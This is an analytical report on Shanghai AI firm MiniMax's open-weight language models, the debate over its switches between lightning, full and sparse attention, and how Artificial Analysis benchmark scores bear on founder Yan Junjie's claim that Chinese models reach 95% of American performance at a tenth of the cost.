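# How developers and analysts outside China received MiniMax's open-weight models, and what this says about Yan Junjie's claims of catching up

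## MiniMax's models and Yan Junjie's claims about catching up

MiniMax is an AI company in Shanghai that makes models for text, speech, music and video. Its founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, was a vice president at the computer-vision company SenseTime until he and a few colleagues set up MiniMax in December 2021, according to a profile in the AI newsletter Turing Post. MiniMax's best-known consumer products are Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, a video generator. The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its shares more than doubled that day. Since January 2025 it has also published language models that anyone can download and run. Over the same period, Yan has said several times how close Chinese models have come to the best American ones. The response to MiniMax's models from developers and analysts abroad is one way to check his claims.

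### The models

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so others can download it, run it on their own machines and often train it further, within the limits of the licence. The developer need not publish the code or training data, according to the glossary for *Invest in Progress*, the podcast of the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage. Yan usually says "open source", but MiniMax has published weights and technical papers while keeping its training infrastructure private.

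Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and providers charge by the token. So a claim that a model is cheap is in the first place a claim about the cost of processing a token. MiniMax has kept that cost down with a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the model contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The M2 model has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, according to MiniMax's own paper, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Of its 229.9 billion parameters, any one token passes through only 9.8 billion, and these are the active parameters. (The share is a little over 4%, higher than 8 in 256, because every token also goes through parts that all tokens share, such as the attention layers.)

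The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters because the machine has to keep every expert loaded, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains using Mixtral, an older French model. At one byte per parameter, M2 takes up about 230 gigabytes, and M4, the newest MiniMax model, would take up more than 2.7 terabytes.

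The models also differ in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the text before it. Full attention, the standard method, compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Lightning attention, MiniMax's version of linear attention, keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. Sparse attention compares each token with a selected part of the earlier text. MiniMax has used all three, and its switches between them started an argument among developers.

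| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 15 January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | Mostly lightning, about one-eighth full |
| M1 | 16 June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | As in Text-01 |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | Full |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | Sparse |
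| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Sparse |

Nearly all these sizes come from MiniMax itself. The M3 figures are from the company's model card, which the research firm SemiAnalysis quotes, and the M4 figures are from MiniMax's launch announcement. The active count for Text-01 comes from the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Between M2 and M3, MiniMax also released M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7, which improved through further training, not a larger model. It now also offers M3.1 Flash.

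M2 has about a fifth as many active parameters as Text-01, and M4 has nearly seven times as many as M2. Yan made his best-known claim about cost in December 2025, when M2 was about two months old. Whatever was true of M2's price may not be true of M4's.

### Openness, and the first claims of parity

In January 2025, the month MiniMax released Text-01, Yan said that if the company could start over, "we would have gone open source on day one". The English-language outlet KrASIA quoted him in *Forget the price wars* (2025), an article adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. In Turing Post's version, he blamed the mistake on inexperience, as MiniMax was his first company.

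Yan reasoned that technical progress drives the industry, so a company needs a reputation for technology. He also thought Chinese firms were wrong to believe that more users make a model improve faster, and wrong to spend heavily on buying traffic. According to Turing Post, he also argued that models converge in quality much faster than the communities around them do, and that a company that is not clearly first has little choice but to open its models. He compared this to Android and iOS, where Apple can stay closed because it controls the relationship with the user. By this reasoning, open weights are the strategy of a company that is behind. They should increase trust and adoption among outside developers, and one can look for evidence of both.

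MiniMax made bolder claims about performance that year than Yan later did. KrASIA wrote that Text-01 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several standard tests while using a tenth of GPT-4o's compute. In June, the company said that M1 equalled the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had cost a fraction as much to train, Sternlicht (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

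### Ninety-five per cent at a tenth of the cost

The figure most associated with Yan falls short of parity. Lawrence Burns, an investment manager at Scottish Mortgage, visited him in China in December 2025 and came away with an estimate that the best Chinese models reached about 95% of the performance of the top American ones, at a tenth of the cost. TMTPost's *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？*, a Chinese report of 8 November 2026 on Burns's podcast interview with Yan, describes the visit and the estimate.

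The number comes from Burns's account of a conversation, and Yan named no test behind it. The wording may not be exact either, since the interview was in English and TMTPost translated it into Chinese. Yan did not reject the figure on the podcast and went on to talk about "the last 5%", so it is fair to treat the estimate as his. But Burns is not a neutral witness, because Scottish Mortgage bought into MiniMax at the January 2026 listing, a few weeks after the visit. Yan was therefore talking to a prospective shareholder.

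Unless the test is specified, 95% can mean a small gap or a large one. If the leading model solves 80 out of 100 tasks and the follower solves 76, the follower is at 95% and fails 24 tasks where the leader fails 20. If the leader solves 98 and the follower 93, the ratio is still about 95%, but the follower fails more than three times as often, which someone who leaves a model to work unattended would notice at once. The ratio also depends on which tests go into the score and what counts as zero on its scale. Checking Yan's claim therefore requires a published score and a date. It also helps to measure how many months a Chinese model takes to reach a level that an American one has already reached.

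"A tenth of the cost" is just as vague. In KrASIA's article on Text-01, it meant a tenth of GPT-4o's computation. Burns's account says only "cost", which could mean the cost of training or running the model, or the price to the customer. Yan was most specific in late January 2026, when Yang Shasha interviewed him for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper (*MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*). He said that M2 matched top models in areas such as coding and the use of software tools, at a tenth of their price. This claim is the easiest to test because it names a model and specific kinds of work, and providers publish their prices.

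A low price alone does not prove that MiniMax's tokens cost little to produce, though, because the company is losing money. It had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted net loss of $293 million, according to TMTPost. The loss includes research spending, so it does not show that MiniMax sells tokens for less than they cost to produce. A low price per token also does not settle what a job costs, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish it.

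### Where the gap came from

Yan also gave a long interview to the Chinese entrepreneur Luo Yonghao in December 2025. In the passage that Turing Post quotes, Yan said that researchers working on speech recognition at a Chinese company around 2014 had found the scaling law, by which models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He meant Baidu, where he had been an intern. "We didn't capitalize on it," he said. In this passage, Yan explains the American lead as a missed opportunity but doesn't estimate the size of the gap.

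He returned to the subject in the *Global Times* interview, saying that the field's most important findings had come from abroad and rested on a long build-up of people, methods and organisation. He said OpenAI began work on text models around 2018 and on models that combine text with images or sound around 2021, so Chinese developers should be less far behind on the second kind. He thought that open text models had come much closer to the world's best during 2025, and said the gap was always changing.

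In the same interview he said that compute (processing power) and data were not sticking points, since innovation could get round both, and that the biggest barrier was talent. Ten months later, on the podcast, he told Burns that compute had always been a constraint, especially for a Chinese company. The two statements are compatible if engineers can work around the constraint, but the emphasis had changed a great deal. The audience had also changed, from a state newspaper's to a foreign shareholder's. MiniMax's own account of M4 supports what he told Burns in November, citing "persistent compute constraints" and a limited domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

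### The last five per cent

Burns asked Yan on the podcast how the two gaps, in performance and in cost, had changed. Yan gave no new percentage. He said the last 5% would take time and might be much harder than the first 95%, and that Chinese and American models had improved at about the same pace over the past three years.

These claims are cautious, but they fit together less well than they seem to. If both sides improve equally fast, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The ratio of their scores can still rise, since a three-point lag is 10% of a leading score of 30 but only 5% of a score of 60. Yan's statement therefore predicts a steady lag in months. A shrinking lag would show that he was too modest, and a growing one would count against him. To catch up, MiniMax would need a way to improve faster than the American companies.

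Yan thinks more efficient inference could help MiniMax catch up. Inference, the running of a trained model, is what customers pay for, but developers also need a great deal of it to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Developers also run models to produce artificial training data. If each run takes less computing, the same chips allow more of this later training, or post-training, which Yan expects to matter more and more. He told Burns that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system anywhere and reach the frontier that way. *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰* (Yang Liang, 2026), a second report of the podcast, describes the aim as narrowing the gap without equal access to the best chips.

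Efficiency savings do help a company with fewer chips, but they may not close the gap, because a company with far more chips gains from the same savings as soon as it adopts them, and MiniMax publishes many of its methods. Yan's argument therefore depends on American labs being slower to become efficient, or less interested in doing so. Burns raised this possibility when he asked whether abundant compute had spoiled them. According to TMTPost, Yan responded by talking about Chinese companies: "constraints made us better engineers and researchers."

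M4 is the first large product of this approach since the interview. MiniMax reported that it used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning. It also reported that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a model from its Chinese rival Moonshot, on Nvidia's GB300. The Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's computing power. The comparison changes both the model and the chip, and it includes no American model. It supports the claim that MiniMax has learned to get a lot out of weak hardware, but that is only half of what Yan needs to show. MiniMax placed M4 at the frontier "of both Chinese and open-source models", a narrower claim than the one it made for M1.

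### Open until AGI

In his last claim on the podcast, Yan promised that MiniMax would keep releasing its models openly until it achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as the point when AI can develop new theories and when scientific breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI", in the words Scottish Mortgage quotes. Because that threshold is high, the promise covers every model MiniMax is likely to release soon. But the threshold is also vague, so the company could one day declare it met.

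He gave commercial reasons as well as idealistic ones. Businesses and governments can run open-weight models on their own equipment and keep control of their data. Outside developers can explore what a company of 500 people has no time for, and MiniMax learns from their work what its models can do and what they lack. The trust itself, Scottish Mortgage, describes the policy more guardedly than Yan does, writing that MiniMax lets customers run the weights without charge "in many cases". Less than a month after the reports of his promise, MiniMax launched M4 without releasing its weights.

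## The dispute over lightning attention and full attention

The argument over MiniMax's attention methods began in October 2025, when the company released M2 without lightning attention, its form of linear attention. MiniMax had used linear attention in a far larger model than anyone before it, and now seemed to be giving the method up. Yan hopes efficiency can make up for scarce compute, so it matters whether attention that uses less compute also makes a model worse.

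### From full attention to lightning attention

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Full attention multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token, which gives one score per pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for the token is the average of the values under those weights. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all n tokens, one per row, each head computes

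softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

QKᵀ has n rows and n columns. Computing it takes n²d multiplications, and multiplying it by V takes another n²d, so each head needs about 2n²d multiplications.

Linear attention drops the softmax, leaving a product of three matrices, and (QKᵀ)V equals Q(KᵀV). Computing KᵀV first avoids the n-by-n table, because KᵀV is only d by d. Each of the two multiplications then takes nd² steps, for a total of 2nd². But softmax lets a head put nearly all its weight on one distant token, and without it linear attention cannot focus as sharply.

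Each attention head in Text-01 has a dimension d of 128. For a text of n = 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words, full attention takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications per head and linear attention about 4.3 billion. The ratio between them is n/d, which is 1,024 here and grows in proportion to the length of the text.

One complication is that a token may draw only on the tokens before it. Full attention handles this by blanking out half the table. Linear attention has no table to blank out, so it has to build KᵀV one token at a time, adding each token's key and value to a running summary S. A graphics chip is fast because it does many things at once, and a chain of 131,072 steps, each waiting for the one before, wastes most of it. MiniMax's paper on Text-01, *MiniMax-01* (2025), describes how lightning attention gets round this by cutting the text into blocks of B tokens. For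 each block, the chip does the following:

1. It computes (QKᵀ)V within the block, blanking out later tokens as full attention does.
2. It multiplies the block's queries by S, which covers everything before the block.
3. It adds the two results, then adds the block's own KᵀV to S and moves on.

The work inside the blocks adds about 2nBd to the computation. With blocks of 128 tokens, that would double the total and halve the ratio to 512, but the total would still grow only in proportion to n. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a form in which each step also multiplies S by a fixed number below one, so older text gradually has less influence.

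Outside tests support MiniMax on speed. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) used one Nvidia A800 chip to time several methods that keep a running summary. Lightning attention was by far the fastest of these, and about as fast as sliding-window attention that compares each token with only the 512 most recent ones.

### Why one layer in eight stayed full

The summary S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head regardless of the text's length, so it cannot keep every detail. MiniMax found that models with only lightning attention kept up with full-attention models on most tests but did badly at finding a single fact hidden in a long text, so it judged them unsuitable as language models. Text-01 therefore has one layer of full attention after every seven of lightning attention, or 10 full-attention layers out of 80. M1 has the same design.

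One layer in every eight still uses full attention, which keeps the saving in attention computation below eightfold, however efficient the lightning layers become. At 131,072 tokens, a full layer needs 1,024 times as much computation as a lightning layer. Eight full layers therefore need as much as 8,192 lightning layers, while a group of one full and seven lightning layers needs as much as 1,031, a 7.95-fold saving. The saving for the whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of its work, and it almost disappears on short texts. The formulas in *MiniMax-01* for a model without experts, filled in with Text-01's width and number of heads, give a total saving of about 3.1-fold at 131,072 tokens and less than 1.2-fold at 8,192.

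MiniMax had evidence that its hybrid of lightning and full attention also performed well. It trained two models of 28 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with the hybrid. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the hybrid scored 32.2 and the full-attention model scored 28.2. The two were almost level on the knowledge test MMLU and on school mathematics. In a separate trial with models of 3 billion parameters, the lightning hybrid scored 98.0 at finding hidden facts, while the best hybrid with sliding windows scored 57.9. These results favour lightning attention, but Text-01 is sixteen times as large as the 28-billion-parameter models.

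### The reception of Text-01 and M1

MiniMax promoted Text-01 largely on how much text it could take in. The company trained the model on up to 1 million tokens at a time and reported that it could handle 4 million in use, 20 to 32 times the limits of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This seems to have made little impression on the American business press. When M1 came out five months later, Sternlicht (2025), in *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*, still introduced MiniMax as a company best known for AI-generated video games. She called M1's million-token limit its other big selling point, after cost. The limit was five times that of OpenAI's o3 or Claude Opus 4, but she noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it and some of Meta's Llama models went up to 10 million.

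A high limit is of little use if the model can't find information in the text. M1 did well at this in MiniMax's own tests, reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). One test hides several similar items in a text of 128,000 tokens and asks for a particular one. M1 scored 73.4, compared with 76.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56.5 for o3. At a million tokens, M1 scored 56.2 and Gemini 58.8. The hybrid design therefore still retrieved information well at full size.

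M1's cost got more attention. MiniMax said it had spent $534,700 on renting computers, and Sternlicht presented this as the cost of training M1, nearly 200 times less than the $100 million or more that experts estimated for GPT-4o. She qualified the figure with "if accurate" and noted that nobody outside MiniMax had yet confirmed the company's claims. Developers had quickly confirmed the performance of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but had been disappointed by Manus, an AI agent that turned out to make many errors. It was not yet clear whether M1 would live up to MiniMax's claims. Sternlicht also thought M1 might meet the same suspicion as DeepSeek, whose account of its chips many experts had doubted. Investors barely reacted to M1, with Nvidia's shares falling less than 0.5% in the week of its release, compared with 17% in a single day over R1.

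Whether or not the number is true, the bigger problem is that the ratio of 200 compares the cost of one stage of M1's training with the cost of all of GPT-4o's. The $534,700 paid only for M1's reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. That is about 258,000 chip-hours at a little over $2 each, so the figure is plausible for that stage. Before it, MiniMax had trained Text-01 from scratch and then on another 7.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the extra tokens alone needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, that would take 1.4 million chip-hours, more than five times as many as the reinforcement learning. The whole model may still have cost much less than GPT-4o.

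M1's reinforcement learning was cheap partly because of lightning attention, but MiniMax also credited CISPO, its new algorithm for this stage. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, a model without lightning attention, CISPO reached the same score as a rival algorithm in half as many training steps. MiniMax also calculated that M1 needed about 25% of the computation of DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. This suggests that lightning attention saves computation, though the two models also differ in other ways.

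### Why M2 went back to full attention

M2 came out four months after M1, with full attention in all 62 layers. So many developers asked why that MiniMax (2025) published an explanation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Its main reason was that the usual benchmarks had not shown the hybrid's weaknesses. The hybrid matched full attention on them while MiniMax was developing Text-01, but at larger scale it had clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on linking several facts. The team devised substitute tests for this and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up on them. It did not know whether the improvement would hold in a still larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. MiniMax gave no scores for the loss, either in this article or in the account of attention in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*,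 so the most important evidence against lightning attention is the company's word. That word is fairly credible, because MiniMax was admitting a fault in its own flagship design.

The tools for running efficient attention were also immature. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had already had a related problem. During its reinforcement learning, the training software and the software that ran the model gave the same tokens different probabilities, and the model stopped improving until engineers raised the precision of its output layer. Linear attention also worked poorly with prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on the opening of a text and reuses it when the same opening comes back. Coding agents benefit greatly from prefix caching because they repeatedly send the same files and history. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, an outside reading of the M2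 paper, Raschka points out that these are faults of current software, not inherent limits of every efficient method.

MiniMax also tried to replace some of M2's full attention with sliding windows. It varied the proportion of full attention and mixed the two methods both between layers and within them, training the variants on hundreds of billions and sometimes trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives scores for the two designs:

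| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Word extraction from 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Word extraction from 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from a long prompt (MTOB, one direction) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
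| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

MiniMax ran the last three tests after further training on example answers. Full attention performs clearly better on long texts. The results on shorter texts are mixed, and Raschka rightly called the outcome "more nuanced than a simple win for full attention".

These numbers are weaker evidence against efficient attention in general, because they concern sliding windows rather than lightning attention. MiniMax also added the windows to a model already trained with full attention, and by its own analysis the heads that retrieve distant information form early and hardly change later. A model trained with windows from the start might do better. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi got a different result in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), where hybrids with sliding windows matched or beat full attention once each head could learn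 to give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had tried something similar, a "sink" token that absorbs unneeded weight, but did not think this was the source of its own problems.

### Had MiniMax killed efficient attention?

Many readers took MiniMax's return to full attention as evidence that efficient attention had failed in general. Torsten Scholak, whose team was building hybrid models and so had a stake in the answer, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) that by 29 October 2025, two days after M2's release, "the internet was convinced: efficient attention is dead". He objected that MiniMax had not said this. It had said that it was still working on efficient attention, which had "some way to go" before it could beat full attention in industrial systems. Scholak was clearly right, since MiniMax's article ends with a list of what the field should prepare for the switch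 to efficient attention.

Scholak mistakenly wrote that MiniMax had converted a full-attention model into a lightning hybrid and had seen its performance drop. The failed conversion used sliding windows, and the lightning hybrids had a separate problem with multi-hop reasoning. Merging the two problems makes the published evidence against lightning attention look stronger than it is.

Scholak thought full attention was a sensible choice for a single long chain of reasoning because of a recent technique called Delethink. It has a model reason in pieces of about 8,000 tokens and delete most of each piece before starting the next, so the computation no longer grows with the square of the length. But M2 keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, and MiniMax warned users that removing it hurts performance. The text therefore keeps growing, and full attention takes more computation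 with every turn. Scholak expected hybrids to eventually be better for this kind of work. He pointed to Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, which uses a search to decide which layers need full attention, but conceded that Nvidia had shown this approach working only in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and that full attention remained the safe choice at M2's size.

A day later, Moonshot gave Scholak a better example by releasing Kimi Linear, a hybrid with three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. He said it matched or beat DeepSeek's compressed form of full attention on reasoning tests, cut the memory for stored keys and values by 75%, and generated text six times as fast at a million tokens. This is the strongest result from the time in favour of hybrids, and it contradicts MiniMax's view that no efficient method was ready. It is weaker evidence for lightning attention, because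 Kimi Linear keeps twice the share of full-attention layers that Text-01 did and learns how fast each part of its summary should fade, whereas lightning attention uses a fixed rate. Kimi Linear is also much smaller than M2, at 48 billion parameters, and MiniMax's losses had appeared only at scale.

LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang software for running open-weight models, took a similar view to Scholak's. Its *No Free Lunch* describes M2's design as "not a rejection" of efficient attention but a practical choice given the tools available at the time. LMSYS had invited MiniMax's team to supply the analysis, so it is good evidence of what MiniMax meant but not an independent check on whether MiniMax was right. *No Free Lunch* also describes the sliding-window variants as failing "without exception" on agent tasks, which is harsher than the mixed scores MiniMax later published.

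In May 2026, VentureBeat still reported that linear and windowed methods had both shown "severe reasoning deficits" at scale, and called the results definitive. The drop it cited, from 90 to 72 on word extraction, comes from the sliding-window trial.

### Sparse attention in M3 and M4

MiniMax returned to efficient attention with M3, seven months after M2, but not to lightning attention. Its new method, MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), keeps the softmax but applies it to fewer tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how MSA divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component, the index, roughly scores every earlier token and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the top 16 blocks, which always include the one containing the current token. This limits attention to 2,048 tokens,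 however long the text is. During training, the index learns to match the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens.

MiniMax's method differs from a sliding window because it selects tokens based on the text's content, and from lightning attention because it keeps the original keys and values available. Elie Bakouch of the AI company Prime Intellect highlighted this last feature when MiniMax previewed the method, and VentureBeat wrote that it solved the precision and prefix-caching problems that had held MiniMax back.

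MSA also reduces computation more than Text-01's hybrid did. By Lai and colleagues' formulas, and assuming the index uses vectors of 128 numbers, attention in their test model takes a sixteenth of the computation of full attention at 131,072 tokens. The figure for Text-01's hybrid was just over an eighth. At about a million tokens, the reduction reaches 28.4-fold, as they report. It cannot exceed 32-fold in this model because the index still compares each token with every earlier one, though with much less computation than full attention.

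The test model also provides the best direct comparison with full attention that MiniMax has published. It has 109 billion parameters, and the team trained one version with full attention and another with MSA on 3 trillion tokens each. MSA scored 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU, 66.6 against 67.7 on BBH, and 77.5 against 75.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. A third version switched to MSA late in training, much as the failed sliding-window models had. After extra training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. Its largest reported loss was 2.1 points, on picking out relevant passages. In a smaller trial, a sliding window with the same token budget predicted text from agent tasks less well than MSA throughout training. These results favour sparse attention and weaken the case that efficient attention must reduce quality.

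But MiniMax's own warning from 2025 still applies. The hybrid in Text-01 had also seemed to match full attention on standard tests, and its weakness appeared only in larger models. The test model is about a quarter of M3's size. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in retrieval from long texts, and they leave reinforcement learning, the stage where M1 had problems, to later work. When it announced M3, MiniMax claimed only that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities".

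The reported speedups depend on the baseline. Lai and colleagues found that, at a million tokens, MSA processed a prompt 14.2 times faster and wrote the answer 7.6 times faster than a matched model with full attention. MiniMax claimed that M3 was more than 9 times faster at processing a prompt and more than 15 times faster at writing the answer, with a twentieth of the computation per token. The model card quoted by SemiAnalysis gives M2 as the baseline for these figures, also at a million tokens. But M2 differs from M3 in size as well as attention, and it accepts only 192,000 tokens. The M3 figures therefore measure progress from one product to the next, so the smaller experiment by Lai and colleagues is the better measure of what MSA contributes.

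M4 uses MSA2, a revised version of MSA, in all 68 of its attention layers. MSA has to store every key and value in case a later token needs them, which takes up the fast memory that MiniMax is short of. In MSA2, heads share more of what they store, and M4 keeps most of it on ordinary solid-state drives. The index identifies in advance which blocks the next layers will need, so that they arrive in time. MiniMax reported that MSA2 needs a quarter of MSA's storage per token and is 4.48 times faster at processing prompts and 8 times faster at generating text. These figures don't show how MSA2 compares with full attention in quality. According to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, MiniMax plans to release M4's weights within weeks. Until then, developers elsewhere cannot test MSA2 on their own machines.

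## How Artificial Analysis ranked the models

Testers outside China can use M4 through MiniMax's paid service without waiting for its weights. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has tested MiniMax's main models since M2 alongside their American and Chinese rivals. Its Intelligence Index gives each model a single dated score, so it may offer a way to check Yan's figure of 95%.

### How the Index is built

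The Index is a weighted average of test results on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests for version 5, which came out in October 2026:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works on long business projects with many files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across simulated office apps | 5% | Yes |
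| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical jobs by typing commands | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research in the same way | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions or declines to guess | 15% | Yes |
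| HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 10% | No |

Private tests make up 60% of the Index. Artificial Analysis or its partners withhold the questions or answers to these tests so that developers cannot train on them. Tests in which the model uses tools, such as a command line, make up 70%. Nearly all of the Index is in English, so a Chinese model's ability in Chinese does not raise its score.

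Other language models do part of the marking. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias a judge may have towards its own model family. This spreads any favouritism among three American companies, but it would not remove a bias that all three judges share. None of the judges is a Chinese model.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests once the best models do too well on them, so scores from different versions of its index cannot be compared. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped a mathematics competition, a programming test and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. It added practical office tasks, physics research problems and a test that penalises made-up answers. The top score fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported, though no model had become worse.

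M3's score fell from 55 on 8 June 2026 to 44 eight days later, when version 4.1 of the index replaced version 4.0. Its closest Chinese rivals, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell by 11 and 12 points. On version 5, M3 scores 19. Comparisons are therefore useful only between models scored on the same version.

### From M2 to M4

Text-01 and M1 came out when Artificial Analysis was using versions 1 and 2 of its Index. It now marks M1 as deprecated and lists no Index score for it, so the comparison has to start with M2.

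M2 was MiniMax's high point on the Index, scoring 61 on version 3.0 in October 2025, a record for an open-weight model. VentureBeat placed it close behind OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. But Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) cautioned that M2, though strongest at using tools and following instructions, might do worse than DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B on some general tasks. It also reported that M2 used 120 million tokens to complete the tests, tied with Grok 4 for the most of any model, which partly offset its low price.

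MiniMax soon lost the lead among open-weight models. In February, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) scored M2.5 at 42 on version 4.0, well behind GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 50, and Kimi K2.5, at 47. M2.5 was better than M2.1 at practical work, but its hallucination rate rose from 67% to 88%, almost as high as M2's 89%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. Token use was no longer a problem, as M2.5 used 56 million tokens for the full set of tests.

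M2.7 recovered the lost ground within weeks. In March it scored 50, the same as GLM-5, and its hallucination rate fell to 34%. According to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), running the tests cost $176 with M2.7 and $547 with GLM-5. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had led version 4.0 of the Index with the same score, at a cost of $2,322. This is the Index result that best supports Yan, because it puts MiniMax roughly three months behind OpenAI at about a thirteenth of the cost.

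M3 scored 55 in June, one point ahead of Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and Artificial Analysis said it would be the leading open-weight model once MiniMax released the weights. Its hallucination rate was low, at 16%, mostly because it attempted only 31% of the factual questions. It got 15% right. When version 4.1 came out, M3 tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. By December 2026, M3's score of 19 on version 5 was below the median of 23 for large open-weight models. The smaller M3.1 Flash scored 29.

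MiniMax recovered with M4, which scored 47 in December, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A review on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) put M4 12th overall, behind eleven closed models. Artificial Analysis also has a list of 99 entries in which M4 is 41st, probably because that list counts different settings of the same model separately. It currently labels M4 proprietary, so M4 will share first place among open-weight models only if MiniMax releases the weights, which it has not yet done.

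Long command-line tasks accounted for much of M4's 28-point rise over M3. The Chinese outlet IT之家 listed the results for each test in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). M4 completed 56% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench and 43% on its science version, compared with 2% and less than 1% for M3. At the weights in the table above, these two tests contributed almost 12 of the 28 points. M4 scored 33% on FrontierCode, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 25%, but Kimi scored higher on Terminal-Bench, at 68%.

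Arena, an independent site that ranks models by having people compare their answers, also placed M4 first among open-weight models for both coding and agent work, according to Huxiu. That ranking doesn't show how far M4 is behind the closed models.

### Why the gap widened in version 5

In September 2026, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's ranking. When version 5 launched on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gap of 12 points, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

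One possible reason is that Chinese companies had tuned their models to public tests. Artificial Analysis was worried about such tuning in general. In September it had doubled the share of private tests in the Index to 40% "to prevent gaming", and version 5 raised the share again. If tuning were the main cause, the gap should be widest on the private tests.

Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public. Kimi scored 37% and 34% on them, while Opus scored 68% and 59%. Together these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points between the models. On another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi had the highest score of any model. The likelier explanation for the gap is that the older tests had become too easy to separate the leading models from the rest. Tuning to public tests may still have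 played some part, because developers have had little more chance to tune a model for a newly released test than for a private one.

The change of version matters a great deal for Yan's claim. If the leader scored about 60 in September, the best Chinese model was at about 95% of its level, as Yan had said. A month later, the figure on the new tests was 79%.

### The 95% claim within one version

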